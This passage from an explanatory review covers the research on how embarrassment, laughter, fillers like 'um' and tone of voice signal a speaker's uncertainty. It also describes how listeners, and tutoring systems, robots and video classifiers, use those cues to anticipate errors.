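Participants also gave more money to the blushing opponent and thought her less likely to cheat again. Half of them had read that the experimenters had told her to cheat, which should have made her motive clear, but the blush helped equally whether or not participants had read this. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that a blush backfires when motives are unclear, although an earlier study with written stories did.

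The embarrassed face, with the lowered gaze, pressed lips and touched cheek of Keltner's display, had the opposite effect. People had recognised this expression as embarrassment in Dijk, de Jong and Peters's *The remedial value of blushing in the context of transgressions and mishaps*. But when the woman showed it after cheating in a moral test, participants thought she was amused and trusted her less than when she showed no expression. A suppressed smile that looks like embarrassment after someone trips looks smug after they have taken your money.

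A blush is good evidence that someone minds what others think, but it doesn't show why, because people also blush when others praise them or wrongly suspect them. It is also of limited use to a listener. According to Feinberg and colleagues, it usually appears 15 to 20 seconds after a mishap, and the conversation may have moved on by then. Listeners can't see a blush over the telephone, and even in person, its visibility depends on skin tone and thickness, according to De Jong and colleagues.

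### When laughing it off works better

People who have made a harmless mistake can show embarrassment or laugh at themselves. *Transcending Embarrassment* compared the two reactions in six studies with 3,204 participants. In most of them, participants imagined meeting a friend's cousin at a party and hearing the cousin describe a recent blunder. The cousin was either embarrassed, and looked away and turned red, or amused, and smiled, laughed and made fun of the blunder.

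When the blunder had hurt nobody, participants judged the amused cousin to be warmer and more competent than the embarrassed one, but no more or less moral. In the first study, the amused cousin scored 1.24 standard deviations higher on resilience and 0.85 higher on social competence, both large differences. Participants seem to have thought that someone who blushes over a trivial slip is too self-conscious. Laughing lost its advantage as the harm to others grew, and in some cases looked worse than embarrassment, because the person who laughed seemed not to care.

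This weakens the case for showing embarrassment but does not overturn it. Both reactions reflected well on the person to some extent, and the comparison is with laughter, so it does not show that a straight face would have been better. Feinberg and colleagues also measured trust in someone's motives, which is separate from confidence in their abilities. An observer could easily hand tickets to a flustered person and still prefer somebody calmer to give a presentation.

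The written description of the embarrassed cousin also left out smiling, while the people Keltner studied were smiling and trying not to. Many real cases lie between the blushing cousin and the laughing one. When participants rated the feelings behind each reaction, they gave the laughing cousin 4.16 for embarrassment and the blushing cousin 6.09. They evidently did not think that laughter rules out embarrassment, though the story itself may have raised both scores.

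The radio announcer who joked about getting the temperature wrong was following roughly this advice. Joking has a drawback when the listener needs to take the mistake seriously. *The impression management benefits of humorous self disclosures* (2020) found that people can be less inclined to believe an unflattering disclosure when the speaker makes it funny. If someone laughs while saying they are hopeless with dates, the listener may disbelieve an accurate warning and write down the wrong date.

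### Laughter at trouble

Most laughter in conversation has little to do with jokes. Robert Provine, who collected 1,200 cases of laughter in public places, reported in 1993 that only 10% to 20% followed a remark that was even slightly funny. Speakers laughed about 46% more than the people they were talking to. If laughter were mainly a response to humour, the listeners should have laughed more. Provine's counts do not show how many of these laughs softened a statement or covered a mistake and how many were just friendly.

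Gail Jefferson, one of the founders of conversation analysis, studied laughter that is not about anything funny. In recordings of people telling others about their troubles, Jefferson noticed in 1984 that the teller often laughed, while the listener usually didn't laugh and answered seriously. Jefferson took the laugh to show that the teller was bearing up, and the serious answer to show that the listener was ready to hear about the trouble.

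A laugh at the end of a remark often invites the listener to laugh along, and a listener who stays silent declines the invitation. When the speaker is reporting a trouble, however, the listener is expected not to join in. Suppose a colleague says "I've just sent the invoice to the wrong client" and gives a short laugh. "Oh no, can you get it back?" is a sympathetic reply, while a hearty laugh might sound like mockery. If the same colleague tells the story a year later to amuse people, a worried question would spoil it.

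Someone overhearing a conversation, or a researcher with a recording, can judge how a listener took a speaker's laugh by whether the listener joined in. The listener may have misread the laugh, though, and friends may laugh together at a mishap that still embarrasses one of them. The listener has to decide whether to join in without this clue, and so needs to know whether the mistake still matters and whether the speaker has offered it as a joke. If the listener can see the speaker, a lowered gaze and a smile the speaker is trying to hold back suggest embarrassment.

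### Do fillers express embarrassment?

Becker and colleagues state that fillers can communicate embarrassment, as can laughter that fills a pause. In *Embarrassment in Dyadic Interaction*, pairs of people took turns asking each other increasingly intimate questions, while a control group had only ordinary questions. As embarrassment rose, both people made less eye contact, gestured more and smiled more, whether they were speaking or listening. Their speech also contained more disturbances. Sitting one metre apart rather than two did not affect how embarrassing the situation was.

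However, "speech disturbances" is a broad term, and an increase in them need not mean more "um". Intimate questions are also harder to answer because a speaker has to decide how much to reveal and how to put it, which can cause hesitation even without embarrassment. The pairs might have stumbled just as much over questions that needed as much care but were not embarrassing.

Becker and colleagues base their claim on a 2009 study by Hawk and colleagues, in which 121 participants tried to identify nine emotions, including embarrassment, from wordless sounds, the tone of spoken sentences or faces. They recognised embarrassment better from faces than from either kind of sound. The recordings were acted, and participants judged them outside any conversation. The study can therefore show how well people recognise acted embarrassment by ear, but not whether embarrassed speakers say "um" more often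 or whether listeners would take an ordinary "um" as a sign of embarrassment.

Laughter is more plausible as a sign of embarrassment than fillers are, because Jefferson's recordings at least show people laughing as they describe things that have gone wrong. The man who could not remember the rates of pay made his embarrassment clear by apologising, not by saying "um".

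## How listeners turn the cues into expectations of error

"Um" affects how far a listener trusts the answer that follows, even though it is a poor sign of embarrassment. Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, showed this by repeating Smith and Clark's three-step quiz and playing the recorded replies to other people. These listeners rated how likely they thought the speaker was to know the answer (the "feeling of another's knowing"). They gave lower ratings to answers that came late or ended on a rising pitch. When the speaker had given a non-answer such as "I don't know", they gave higher ratings to late replies than to quick ones. They evidently understood that hesitation has opposite meanings in answers and non-answers.

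In natural recordings, a late answer often sounds hesitant in other ways too, so Brennan and Williams edited the recordings to separate the cues. They made replies start after one second or five, and put a filler into some pauses and left others silent. The longer delay lowered the ratings for answers and raised them for non-answers. Adding a filler to a pause shifted the ratings in the same directions.

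"Uh" and "um" did not affect the ratings differently, although speakers tend to pause longer after "um". This result does not support Clark and Fox Tree's view that the two words differ in meaning, but it is a weak test because listeners heard the whole delay before giving a rating and did not need the filler to predict its length.

### What listeners expect after "um"

Researchers track listeners' eyes or hands while the speaker is still talking to find out how soon a cue takes effect, which ratings collected after an answer cannot show. In *The Old and Thee, uh, New* (2004), Jennifer Arnold and colleagues showed people four pictures, including a candle and a camel. A recorded voice told them to put the grapes below the candle, then began a second instruction with either "Now put the" or "Now put thee uh". When the recording stopped at that point, 24 people guessed what the speaker was about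 to name. They chose a previously unmentioned object 35% of the time after "the" and 83% after "thee uh".

Another 24 people heard the whole instruction while a device recorded where they looked. "Candle" and "camel" begin with almost the same sounds, so these listeners could not at first tell which word they were hearing. From about a fifth of a second after the word began, they tended to look at the candle if the speaker had been fluent and at the camel, the new object, if the speaker had hesitated.

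The hesitant recordings also had slower words and wider pitch movements, so "uh" was not the only difference. Barr, in *Trouble in Mind*, looked at fillers more closely. Eighteen Americans described abstract shapes, some new and some they had described before, to an assistant who had to pick out the right one. The table shows how they began their descriptions.

| Start of the description | New shape | Familiar shape |
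|---|---|---|
| No filler | 45 | 63 |
| "Uh" | 11 | 23 |
| "Um" | 44 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 104 |

Barr then played recorded descriptions to other people. Some descriptions of a new shape came after "um" and a pause, and others after a cough, a sniffle or someone clearing their throat. The listeners chose the new shape about 0.3 seconds faster after "um", and were more likely to start moving the mouse towards it during the pause. "Uh" had no comparable effect, even though speakers had used it mostly for familiar shapes. Barr was surprised that the listeners' eye movements did not show the effect of "um".

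Some of the benefit of a filler may come from the time it adds. In 2001, Susan Brennan and Michael Schober gave people instructions such as "Move to the yel-, uh, purple square". After hearing "purple", people found the square faster than when the instruction was fluent. Barr and Seyfeddinipur (2009), in *The role of fillers in listener attributions for speaker disfluency*, count this among the studies in which fillers seem to help only by giving listeners longer to think. Kirjavainen and colleagues add, in *Can filled pauses be represented as linguistic items?*, that fillers sometimes help people understand even highly predictable words, which fits a general rise in attention better than an expectation of something difficult.

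Listeners in these experiments never had to decide whether a speaker was wrong. But if listeners look for the most likely reason for a delay, as Clark and Fox Tree suggest, the same "um" could lead them to expect a new object in a picture game and a doubtful answer in a quiz.

### Working out why a speaker hesitated

Listeners could also form expectations without such reasoning. *What's New to You?*, a study of preschool children, suggests as an alternative that people learn from experience that "um" tends to come before new things, and so expect something new whenever they hear it. The two explanations predict different responses to a speaker who has unusual difficulties.

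Arnold, Carla Hudson Kam and Michael Tanenhaus tested such a case in 2007, as Bosker, Quené and colleagues (2014) describe in *Native 'um's elicit prediction of low-frequency referents, but non-native 'um's do not*. When a voice said "Click on thee uh red", listeners looked more at an unidentifiable red symbol than at a familiar red object such as an ice-cream cone. The researchers told other listeners that the speaker had object agnosia, which makes simple objects difficult to recognise. Such a speaker might struggle to name either object, and these listeners no longer favoured the symbol.

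Listeners did not make the same allowance for distraction. Barr and Seyfeddinipur report that people in the 2007 study still expected the speaker to name the difficult object when a loud noise or a beep could have caused the hesitation, although they agreed afterwards that the noise must have been distracting. The noise came within a second of the hesitation, which may have left them too little time to consider it. Barr and Seyfeddinipur also suggest that speakers seldom say "um" to excuse a delay when everyone can hear the cause. If so, listeners had some reason to suspect a further difficulty.

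In Barr and Seyfeddinipur's own experiment, 92 students heard a man or a woman describe abstract pictures. In each test, the screen showed one picture that the students already knew and one that nobody had described before, and the woman described the new one. Either she or the man had given the earlier descriptions of the familiar picture. If the man had given them, both pictures were new to her. Each test description began with either "um" or a noise such as a cough.

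When the woman had given the earlier descriptions, the students moved the mouse an average of 11% of the way towards the new picture after "um" and 1% after a cough, before she had said anything about the picture. The difference appeared about a second after the "um" began. When the man had given the earlier descriptions, the students moved the mouse 1% of the way after "um" and 4% after a cough, a difference that could be due to chance. The students had therefore considered what was new to the speaker, not only what was new to themselves.

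This also answers the objection that coughs might have slowed people down in Barr's earlier experiment, rather than "um" helping them, because a cough should distract people equally whoever gave the earlier descriptions. However, the expectation was mild, and "um" made no further difference once the description had begun.

Orena and White (2015) cite evidence that two-and-a-half-year-olds already use fillers to predict which object a speaker means. This evidence does not settle whether children make the prediction by reasoning about the speaker or by learning a pattern. According to *What's New to You?*, adults produce only about one disfluency per thousand words when they talk to two-year-olds, far fewer than when they talk to other adults. If children learn a pattern, they must learn it from few examples or from conversations they overhear.

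Adults also consider how hard a question is. In *Don't hesitate!*, observers listened to spontaneous questions and answers after the researcher had changed the length of the gap between them. Longer gaps changed observers' opinions of the people answering, but how much depended on whether they expected a long gap, given the mental effort the question seemed to need. For example, three seconds of silence would seem odd before someone gives their own telephone number, but not before they multiply 17 by 24.

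### How much a cue should change the odds

To judge how likely an answer is to be wrong, a listener needs to know how often the speaker is wrong on questions of that kind, how often the cue comes with wrong answers, and how often it comes with answers of any kind. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, combines the three:

P(wrong | cue) = P(cue | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(cue)

P(wrong) is the chance that an answer is wrong, before the listener has noticed any cue. P(cue | wrong) is the share of wrong answers that come with the cue, and P(cue) is the share of all answers that come with it. The result, P(wrong | cue), is the chance that an answer with the cue is wrong.

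Suppose a speaker gets 20% of answers wrong and says "um" before 50% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. The table shows the expected counts for 100 answers.

| | With "um" | Without "um" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Right | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Of the 26 answers with "um", 10 are wrong, so "um" raises the chance of an error from 20% to about 38%. Its absence lowers the chance to about 14%, because 10 of the other 74 answers are wrong.

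An answer with "um" is therefore still more likely to be right than wrong. A listener who rejected all 26 of these answers would judge 74 of the 100 correctly, fewer than the 80 they would get right by believing everything. But a listener who looked up only the answers with "um" would find 10 of the 20 errors, while checking 26 answers at random would find about five on average.

Now suppose that the speaker says "um" before 30% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. It then comes before six of the 20 wrong answers and 24 of the 80 right ones. Six of those 30 answers are wrong, or 20%, which is the same chance of error that the listener started with. A cue is informative only if it is more or less common with wrong answers than with right ones, however common it is overall.

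In the illustrative figures, "um" is two and a half times as common before wrong answers as before right ones. Barr's speakers showed nearly the same ratio, with "um" before 44% of descriptions of new shapes and 17% of familiar ones. New shapes made up 49% of the total, so hearing "um" raised the chance of a new shape to 71%. The quiz example gives a different result with a similar ratio because wrong answers are less common there than new shapes were in Barr's study.

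Combining several cues is harder. If a final rise in pitch were also two and a half times as common with wrong answers as with right ones, and the two cues were otherwise unrelated, hearing both an "um" and a rise would raise the chance of an error in the example from 20% to about 61%. But one difficult search can produce a pause, an "um" and a rising pitch together, so a listener who counts them as three separate warnings will overestimate the chance of an error.

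The object-agnosia experiment fits the logic of this arithmetic, though nobody supposes that listeners do it in their heads. A speaker who finds every object hard to name will hesitate before all of them, so hesitation gives no clue to which one is coming. The experiments show that people adjust their expectations in the right direction, but not whether they do so by the right amount.

### Sounding unsure and sounding dishonest

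A hesitant answer can also make a listener suspect a lie. In *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker are associated*, Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) tested whether people listen for the same things when judging certainty and honesty. They used a program to randomly vary the pitch, loudness and length of different parts of recorded nonsense words. Twenty French speakers heard 880 pairs of these recordings in each of two sessions a week apart. In one session they chose the voice in each pair that sounded more certain, and in the other the one that sounded more dishonest. The researchers worked out what each person was listening for by comparing the average of the recordings that person chose with the others.

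The pattern was almost the same for both questions. Rising pitch at the end, slow speech, and a quieter start to each syllable made a voice sound both unsure and dishonest. So did uneven pitch, while average pitch made no reliable difference. People classed the same voice as both certain and honest in 61% of the pairs. When they heard a pair twice within a session, they repeated their own choice not much more often, 66% to 70% of the time.

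Goupil and colleagues then applied the pattern to new recordings and gave two groups of 20 listeners different accounts of the speakers. One group believed the speakers had been answering questions of varying difficulty, and 17 of them rated the voices with the unreliable pattern as less certain. The other group believed the speakers had been playing poker and might be bluffing. Eight of these listeners took the unreliable pattern as a sign of lying, seven suspected the voices that sounded sure, and five did not reliably distinguish the two. The seven presumably reasoned that a good bluffer would try to sound confident. Listeners who think a speaker has a motive to deceive can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same voice.

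English and Spanish speakers who had never learned French judged certainty the same way French speakers did. Goupil and colleagues take this as evidence that the pattern comes from the physical effects of mental effort on speech rather than from convention. But most of the listeners spoke European languages, and the researchers call for tests with speakers of tone languages and of dialects in which plain statements often end on a rise. Listeners also had little conscious knowledge of how they made these judgments. When asked, for example, they disagreed about whether a doubtful voice rises or falls.

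The experiment shows what makes a voice sound unreliable, but unreliable speakers may not actually speak that way. The speakers Goupil and Aucouturier recorded did end words on a rising pitch when they were unsure of them, so listeners are right about that cue. Listeners also seem to expect speakers to say such words more slowly, but these speakers did not.

Even the effect of rising pitch depends on its setting. Tomlinson and Fox Tree (2009), in *Talking it up*, played students pairs of sentences from a game in which speakers described celebrities, such as "I have two children. I was the Princess of Wales." They edited the first sentence to have either a rise or a fall. Twenty students rated how likely the speaker was to have the facts right, on a scale from 1 to 7. Rising sentences averaged 4.68 and falling ones 4.62, so the rise made no difference. Sentences whose last syllable was drawn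 out averaged 4.36, compared with 4.94 for the rest. Speakers seem to use a rise at the end of an answer to ask for confirmation, but a rise in the middle of a longer description may only show that they have more to say.

In a later experiment, Tomlinson and Fox Tree measured how quickly people noticed a particular word in the second sentence. The combination of pitch and drawn-out syllables in the first sentence affected listeners who thought the speakers had memorised unfamiliar facts from cue cards, but not those who thought the speakers were experts. This suggests that people pay less attention to an expert's hesitations, but the evidence is tentative because the researchers analysed the two groups separately and did not test whether they differed.

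### When words and tone disagree

Speakers sometimes say they are sure in a voice that suggests otherwise. Xiaoming Jiang and Marc Pell studied such mixed messages at McGill University in Montreal. Six actors and public speakers recorded statements in confident, fairly confident, unconfident and neutral voices, with openings such as "I'm confident" or "Perhaps". Sixty listeners rated how confident the voices sounded, giving average scores of 2.3 for unconfident, 3.5 for fairly confident, 4.0 for neutral and 4.5 for confident. Neutral voices sounded more confident than voices meant to sound fairly confident, which suggests that listeners hear certainty in a voice unless something in it suggests doubt.

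When listeners had only tone of voice to judge by, their brain activity differed between confident and unconfident speakers within 200 milliseconds. When the speaker began with a phrase that matched the tone, the difference appeared within 100 milliseconds. Listeners had to work harder when the words and tone conflicted. After "I'm confident" in an unconfident voice, the response involved brain areas that deal with conflicting information. After "Maybe" in a confident voice, the response came later and involved an area that Jiang connects with working out other people's hidden intentions. It would make sense for listeners to wonder why someone who sounds certain says "maybe", since the speaker might be tactful or holding something back.

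Jiang does not report whether listeners believed the words or the tone. Activity in a brain area is weak evidence of what a person is thinking, since most areas are active in many tasks. The voices were also acted. The actors spoke more quietly to sound confident, whereas Goupil and colleagues found that people associate certainty with a louder voice.

### How accurate listeners are

To predict an error from a cue, a listener has to judge how sure the speaker feels, and the speaker's feeling has to be a good guide to whether the answer is right. Listeners judge how sure a speaker feels fairly well. In Brennan and Williams's study, listeners' ratings changed in the right direction with delay, pitch and fillers, and viewers of the Tilburg recordings could tell sure speakers from unsure ones, at least in clips from the two extremes.

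The second part limits how well listeners can detect errors, however closely they pay attention. Many of the adults at Tilburg felt fairly sure of their wrong answers, so a listener who judged their confidence perfectly would have believed them.

Comparing a speaker's answers with one another helps listeners judge which are likely to be wrong. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite a 1984 study by Stephenson that measured how well each person's confidence matched their accuracy across answers. The average correlation was 0.48, so confidence accounted for about 23% of the variation in accuracy. People differed widely, however. Smith and colleagues doubt that the result carries over to eyewitnesses, who have seen something more complex and stressful than a quiz. Witnesses may also feel that they ought to know because they were there, and so overstate their confidence or fill in details they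 do not remember clearly.

A listener who knows the speaker may also recognise their particular way of hesitating. In *Can object identification difficulty be predicted based on disfluencies and eye-movements*, Pistono and Hartsuiker (2023) had people describe a route through a network of pictures, some of them blurred. Blurring did not make speakers more disfluent on average, but a program could predict better than chance, from each person's mixture of disfluencies, whether they were about to name a blurred picture. One person may repeat words when struggling and another may fall silent, so an average over both would hide the pattern.

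Accurate cues can also help people learn. In another of Barr's experiments, participants learned invented names for groups of colours from a supposed expert. Some colours were typical of their group and others were close to the boundary. Participants needed an average of 1.4 rounds of study when the expert sounded unsure only about the borderline colours, compared with 1.9 when the expert's hesitations did not match the groups. These preliminary results came from 12 people and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but they suggest that listeners can use a speaker's doubt to learn which cases are difficult.

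### Speakers whom listeners may misread

The Bayes calculation gives the wrong result if a listener applies figures from one group of speakers to another. People speaking a second language hesitate more often, and in different places, because they also have to search for words and grammar that native speakers find automatically. Suppose one such speaker is wrong 20% of the time, like the speaker in the earlier example, but says "um" before 60% of wrong answers and 50% of right ones. An "um" then raises the chance of an error only to about 23%. A listener who expected the pattern in the earlier example would put it at 38% and trust the speaker too little.

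Listeners seem to make some allowance for this. Bosker and colleagues showed Dutch people pairs of pictures, one of something with a common name, such as a hand, and the other of something with a rarer name, such as a sewing machine. Listeners looked towards the picture with the rarer name before hearing it when a native speaker said "uh", but not when a speaker with a foreign accent did. The researchers had thought the opposite result possible, since rare words are especially hard to find in a second language.

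The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *People track when talkers say 'uh' to predict what comes next* describes a later experiment by Bosker and colleagues in which a native speaker said "uh" before common words instead of rare ones. Listeners learned to look at the common object when they heard that person hesitate. When a speaker had a heavy Romanian accent, listeners learned the usual pattern, with "uh" before rare words, but not the reversed one. They were apparently less ready to learn a foreign speaker's habits, so they may miss a real warning when that speaker's hesitations are informative. But these experiments measured which object people expected, so they do not show that people are equally forgiving when they judge whether a foreign speaker knows the answer.

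Listeners may misread autistic speakers in a different way. *Processing of prosodic cues of uncertainty in autistic and non-autistic adults* (Bellinghausen, Schröder and colleagues, 2024) reports that several studies have found that autistic people vary their pitch over a wider range than others, though research on how they produce prosody shows no clear overall pattern. Goupil and colleagues found that uneven pitch makes a voice sound less certain and less honest, so some autistic speakers might give that impression when they are neither unsure nor lying. Nobody tested this directly in either set of studies. In one study that Bellinghausen and colleagues review, autistic children had a wider measured pitch range, but students who listened to them did not hear their pitch as more varied.

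Autistic listeners seem to recognize doubt in a voice much as others do. Bellinghausen and colleagues asked 28 autistic and 28 non-autistic adults to rate how uncertain a synthetic voice sounded when it gave answers with different combinations of pauses, hesitation sounds and rising pitch. Both groups distinguished the levels of uncertainty. The autistic group rated the voice as slightly less uncertain, but the difference was reliable only when the researchers pooled the ratings for all the cues.

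### Believing the confident

People trust an answer more when they hear no doubt in it. Confident witnesses influence judgements and verdicts more than unconfident ones do, both in court and in the laboratory. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney think people rely on confidence because, when they know nothing else about a speaker, they assume it is a sign of being right. This is a reasonable starting assumption, since confidence and accuracy usually go together.

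Because of this assumption, a speaker who sounds sure without good reason can mislead listeners, unless they discover that the speaker has made an error. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested how such a discovery affects credibility in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. In one of their two experiments, described in The Psychologist, 103 people read conflicting testimony about a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. They found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. They then found the uncertain witness more credible.

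Both witnesses had made the same kind of mistake, so accuracy alone cannot explain the reversal. Tenney and colleagues conclude that people judge calibration, the match between a speaker's confidence and how often the speaker is right. The uncertain witness had sounded unsure about the mistake, so listeners could still rely on that witness's signs of doubt. The confident witness had sounded just as sure when wrong, so listeners had reason to think that the same tone meant little in the testimony about the accident. By Bayes' rule, if a speaker sounds equally confident when right and when wrong, that confidence gives listeners no evidence about which statements to believe.

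In these experiments, college students learned for certain that both witnesses had made a mistake. Outside the laboratory, listeners often don't find out who was right, so a confident speaker can stay credible for a long time. Admitting doubt may therefore help a speaker only when someone checks the answers.

Listeners can also miss the cues if they hear the speaker too late. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how an investigating officer might once have shown a witness a line-up made up entirely of suspects. If the witness hesitantly picked one, the officer might then say that the choice was clearly right, and the witness would express more confidence the next time anyone asked. By the trial, the witness believed the identification was right, and the jury saw a confident person without seeing the hesitation at the line-up months earlier that could have warned them.

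## Systems that read a user's uncertainty

A person who hears "um" before a date may check the date before writing it down. To make a computer react similarly, designers have to build each part of the reaction. Diane Litman and Kate Forbes-Riley at the University of Pittsburgh did so for ITSPOKE, a physics tutor that holds spoken conversations with students. In an example from *Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System* (Litman and Forbes-Riley, 2014), the tutor asks what forces act on a man after he lets go of his keys, and a student doubtfully answers "gravity". The tutor handles the answer in four steps.

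1. It records the student through a headset, and a speech recogniser converts the recording to text.
2. It extracts features of the voice, the words and the point that the lesson has reached.
3. One program classifies the answer as correct or incorrect, and another classifies the student as certain or uncertain.
4. It chooses a reply. After a correct but doubtful answer, it says "Right" and then gives the explanation it would have given after a wrong answer.

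Systems with a camera can add movements of the face, eyes and head in the second step.

A program that classifies doubt learns from labelled recordings. To label them, developers can ask the speakers how sure they were, ask outside judges how sure the speakers seemed, or check whether something had gone wrong. The choice limits what the program can learn, because speakers may not admit their doubts, judges can only label doubt that shows, and people often make errors without feeling any doubt.

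### The physics tutor

An earlier tutor, which taught damage control on ships, treated hedges, fillers and long delays as signs of doubt. In *Student Uncertainty*, Forbes-Riley and Litman describe a 2006 experiment on this tutor by Heather Pon-Barry and colleagues. Students learned significantly more when the tutor gave reminders and paraphrases after every answer, but not when it gave them only after signs of doubt.

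Forbes-Riley and Litman suspected that the detection had been too crude. In their own first experiments, a hidden person listened to the students and judged how uncertain they were, while the students believed they were talking to a computer. A trial with 60 students and a single physics problem found no difference in learning between versions of the tutor, perhaps because the trial was so short.

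In 2007 they tried again with 81 students and five problems. *Examining the Impacts of Dialogue Content and System Automation on Affect Models* (Drummond and Litman, 2011) describes the four versions of the tutor. One gave extra explanations only after wrong answers, and another also gave them after randomly chosen correct answers. A third gave them after wrong answers and after correct answers that sounded doubtful. The fourth also responded to doubt, but varied the form of the explanation in a more complex way. Only students who used the third version learned more than the others. Since the random version also gave extra explanations, the benefit seems to have come from giving them when students were unsure. Forbes-Riley and Litman believed this was the first evidence that responding to uncertainty could improve learning from a computer tutor (*Designing and evaluating a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive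 spoken dialogue tutoring system*, 2011).

In *Spoken Tutorial Dialogue and the Feeling of Another's Knowing* (2009), Litman and Forbes-Riley found that students learned more when they sounded sure of their correct answers and unsure of their wrong ones. The correlation was 0.42 after controlling for what the students already knew. The amount of doubt students showed did not predict how much they learned.

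The results were weaker once a program replaced the hidden person. *Benefits and challenges of real-time uncertainty detection and adaptation* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2011) reports that students did better with the version that responded to doubt, but the difference was reliable for only some of them. The main problem was that the tutor missed much of the students' doubt and so gave too few extra explanations. When it recognised doubt correctly and responded, students' performance improved at that point in the lesson.

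Drummond and Litman later trained a program on the 2007 recordings to detect uncertainty. It correctly classified an average of 54.6% of the certain and uncertain answers given to the automated tutor, compared with 50% for guessing. Training it also on recordings of the first 19 students to use the automated tutor raised the average to 68.3%. A detector may therefore need examples from the system it will run on, even if the lessons are almost the same.

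In the 2014 experiment, 67 students used one of three automated versions. Learning is the share of the possible improvement that students achieved between the first and last test.

| Tutor responded to | All students | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.6% | 38.7% | 54.6% |
| Correctness and disengagement | 51.4% | 62.2% | 40.6% |
| Correctness, disengagement and doubt | 53.2% | 58.8% | 47.5% |

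Across all students, the differences could be due to chance. Men learned more when the tutor responded to disengagement, but they gained nothing further when it also responded to doubt. In an earlier experiment with a hidden judge, responding to doubt helped only women. The groups of men and women in 2014 had between 7 and 16 members each, too few to justify designing different tutors for them.

### Doubt in front of a robot

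*Are You Sure?* (Scherf, Gasche and colleagues, 2024) used speakers' own ratings of their certainty as labels. In Darmstadt, 27 German speakers said which of two fruits was heavier. A person asked some of the questions, and a robot with two arms and an animated face asked the others. In another task, participants said which of two briefly displayed pictures contained more dots. They rated their certainty after each answer, and the researchers sorted the ratings into "certain" and "uncertain".

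A program used features of the face, gaze, head movements, voice and response time. The researchers trained it on all but one of the participants, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each participant. Ten people also judged the recordings without hearing the questions.

| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best combination of features | 72.5% |
| Response time alone | 71.3% |
| Human judges, with picture and sound | 69.6% |
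| Voice alone | 62.5% |
| Gaze alone | 61.2% |
| Head movements alone | 60.3% |
| Face alone | 56.3% |

The best program was slightly more accurate than the judges, but most of its accuracy came from response time. Uncertain answers took an average of 3.0 seconds and certain ones 1.7. The other features added only 1.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and the researchers chose this combination of features because it scored best of several.

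A working robot would also have less information than the researchers had. They marked the end of each question and the start of each answer by hand. They adjusted the features to each participant's range over the whole session, which would not be available in a robot's first conversation with someone.

The most useful cue differed from person to person. For one participant, response time identified doubt with 89% accuracy and the face with 47%. For another, the face was 82% accurate and response time only 63%. A program that adapts to its user might therefore do better than one that applies the same rules to everyone.

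People felt less observed with the robot than with a human questioner (3.15 versus 5.04 on a seven-point scale), and they smiled less. They also spoke louder, perhaps to help speech recognition or to be heard over the robot's noise. However, the program's accuracy did not differ reliably between the two settings. The paper suggests that people spoke louder when they were certain, but according to its averages they spoke louder when they were uncertain, so loudness is a doubtful cue here.

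Self-ratings are probably the closest available measure of how sure someone feels, but participants gave them after answering, when their own hesitation may already have lowered their confidence.

Users can also be unsure what a question means. In *Uncertainty in robot assisted second language conversation practice*, Cumbal, Lopes and Engwall (2020) had a robot use wording and intonation meant to make language learners uncertain. In preliminary results, the learners showed distinctive facial and gaze behaviour. A robot that detects this kind of doubt may need to rephrase its question. Rephrasing is unnecessary when a person understands the question but is unsure of the answer, such as which fruit is heavier.

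### Ambivalence and hesitancy on video

Much of the current work on recognising hesitation uses the dataset described in *BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change* (González-González, Belharbi and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,427 videos that 300 people in Canada recorded of themselves answering questions from an on-screen character. Among other things, the character asked them to name something they enjoyed but wished they would stop doing, and something they kept putting off. The dataset is meant to help online health programmes detect when someone is ambivalent about changing a habit.

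Three trained judges used a long list of cues to look for moments of ambivalence or hesitancy, comparing each person's behaviour with how that person usually behaved. These moments lasted about four seconds on average.

| Channel | Examples from the list | Most used |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Gaze shifts, frowns, eyebrow movements, squints, smiles, pressed lips | Gaze shifts |
| Words | Filler sounds and words, hedges, corrections, repetitions, excuses | Filler sounds |
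| Voice | Pauses, cut-off words, changes of speed or volume, audible breaths, laughs | Pauses |
| Body | Looking away, head shakes and tilts, shrugs, changes of posture | Head shakes |
| Mismatch | Saying yes while shaking the head, smiling while describing a worry | Face against words |

The dataset's definition of hesitancy covers people who are undecided about a behaviour and explicitly excludes hesitation over language or over answering a question. Someone who says "um" while trying to remember who illustrated a book does not count as hesitant, so a good score on the dataset does not show that a system can detect when someone is unsure of an answer.

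The labels also record the judges' impressions rather than the participants' own feelings. Only one judge labelled each video. When all three labelled a small sample, their agreement was 0.65 on whether a video contained hesitation and 0.41 on when it occurred, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the judges relied on pauses and fillers, a program can score well by detecting them, whether or not the person felt torn.

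In 2026, teams competed to identify which videos contained ambivalence or hesitancy and which did not. The score, macro-F1, averages performance on the two kinds of video. Random guessing scores about 0.5, and giving every video the same answer scores about 0.33 if the two kinds are equally common. The winning team scored 0.796 and the organisers' baseline scored 0.345, according to *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (Martins, Pisaia and colleagues, 2026).

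Words were the most useful evidence. *Team RAS in 11th ABAW Competition* (2026) describes the second-placed system, which scored 0.74 from transcripts alone and 0.78 with voice, face and surroundings added. *Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026), the winning entry, reports that general-purpose video and audio features did little better than chance. Features designed for emotional speech helped, but no method the winners tried made facial data useful. The judges, however, had cited facial cues more often than any others. Programs may still be poor at reading faces, or the judges may have noticed a glance mainly because the words had already suggested hesitation.

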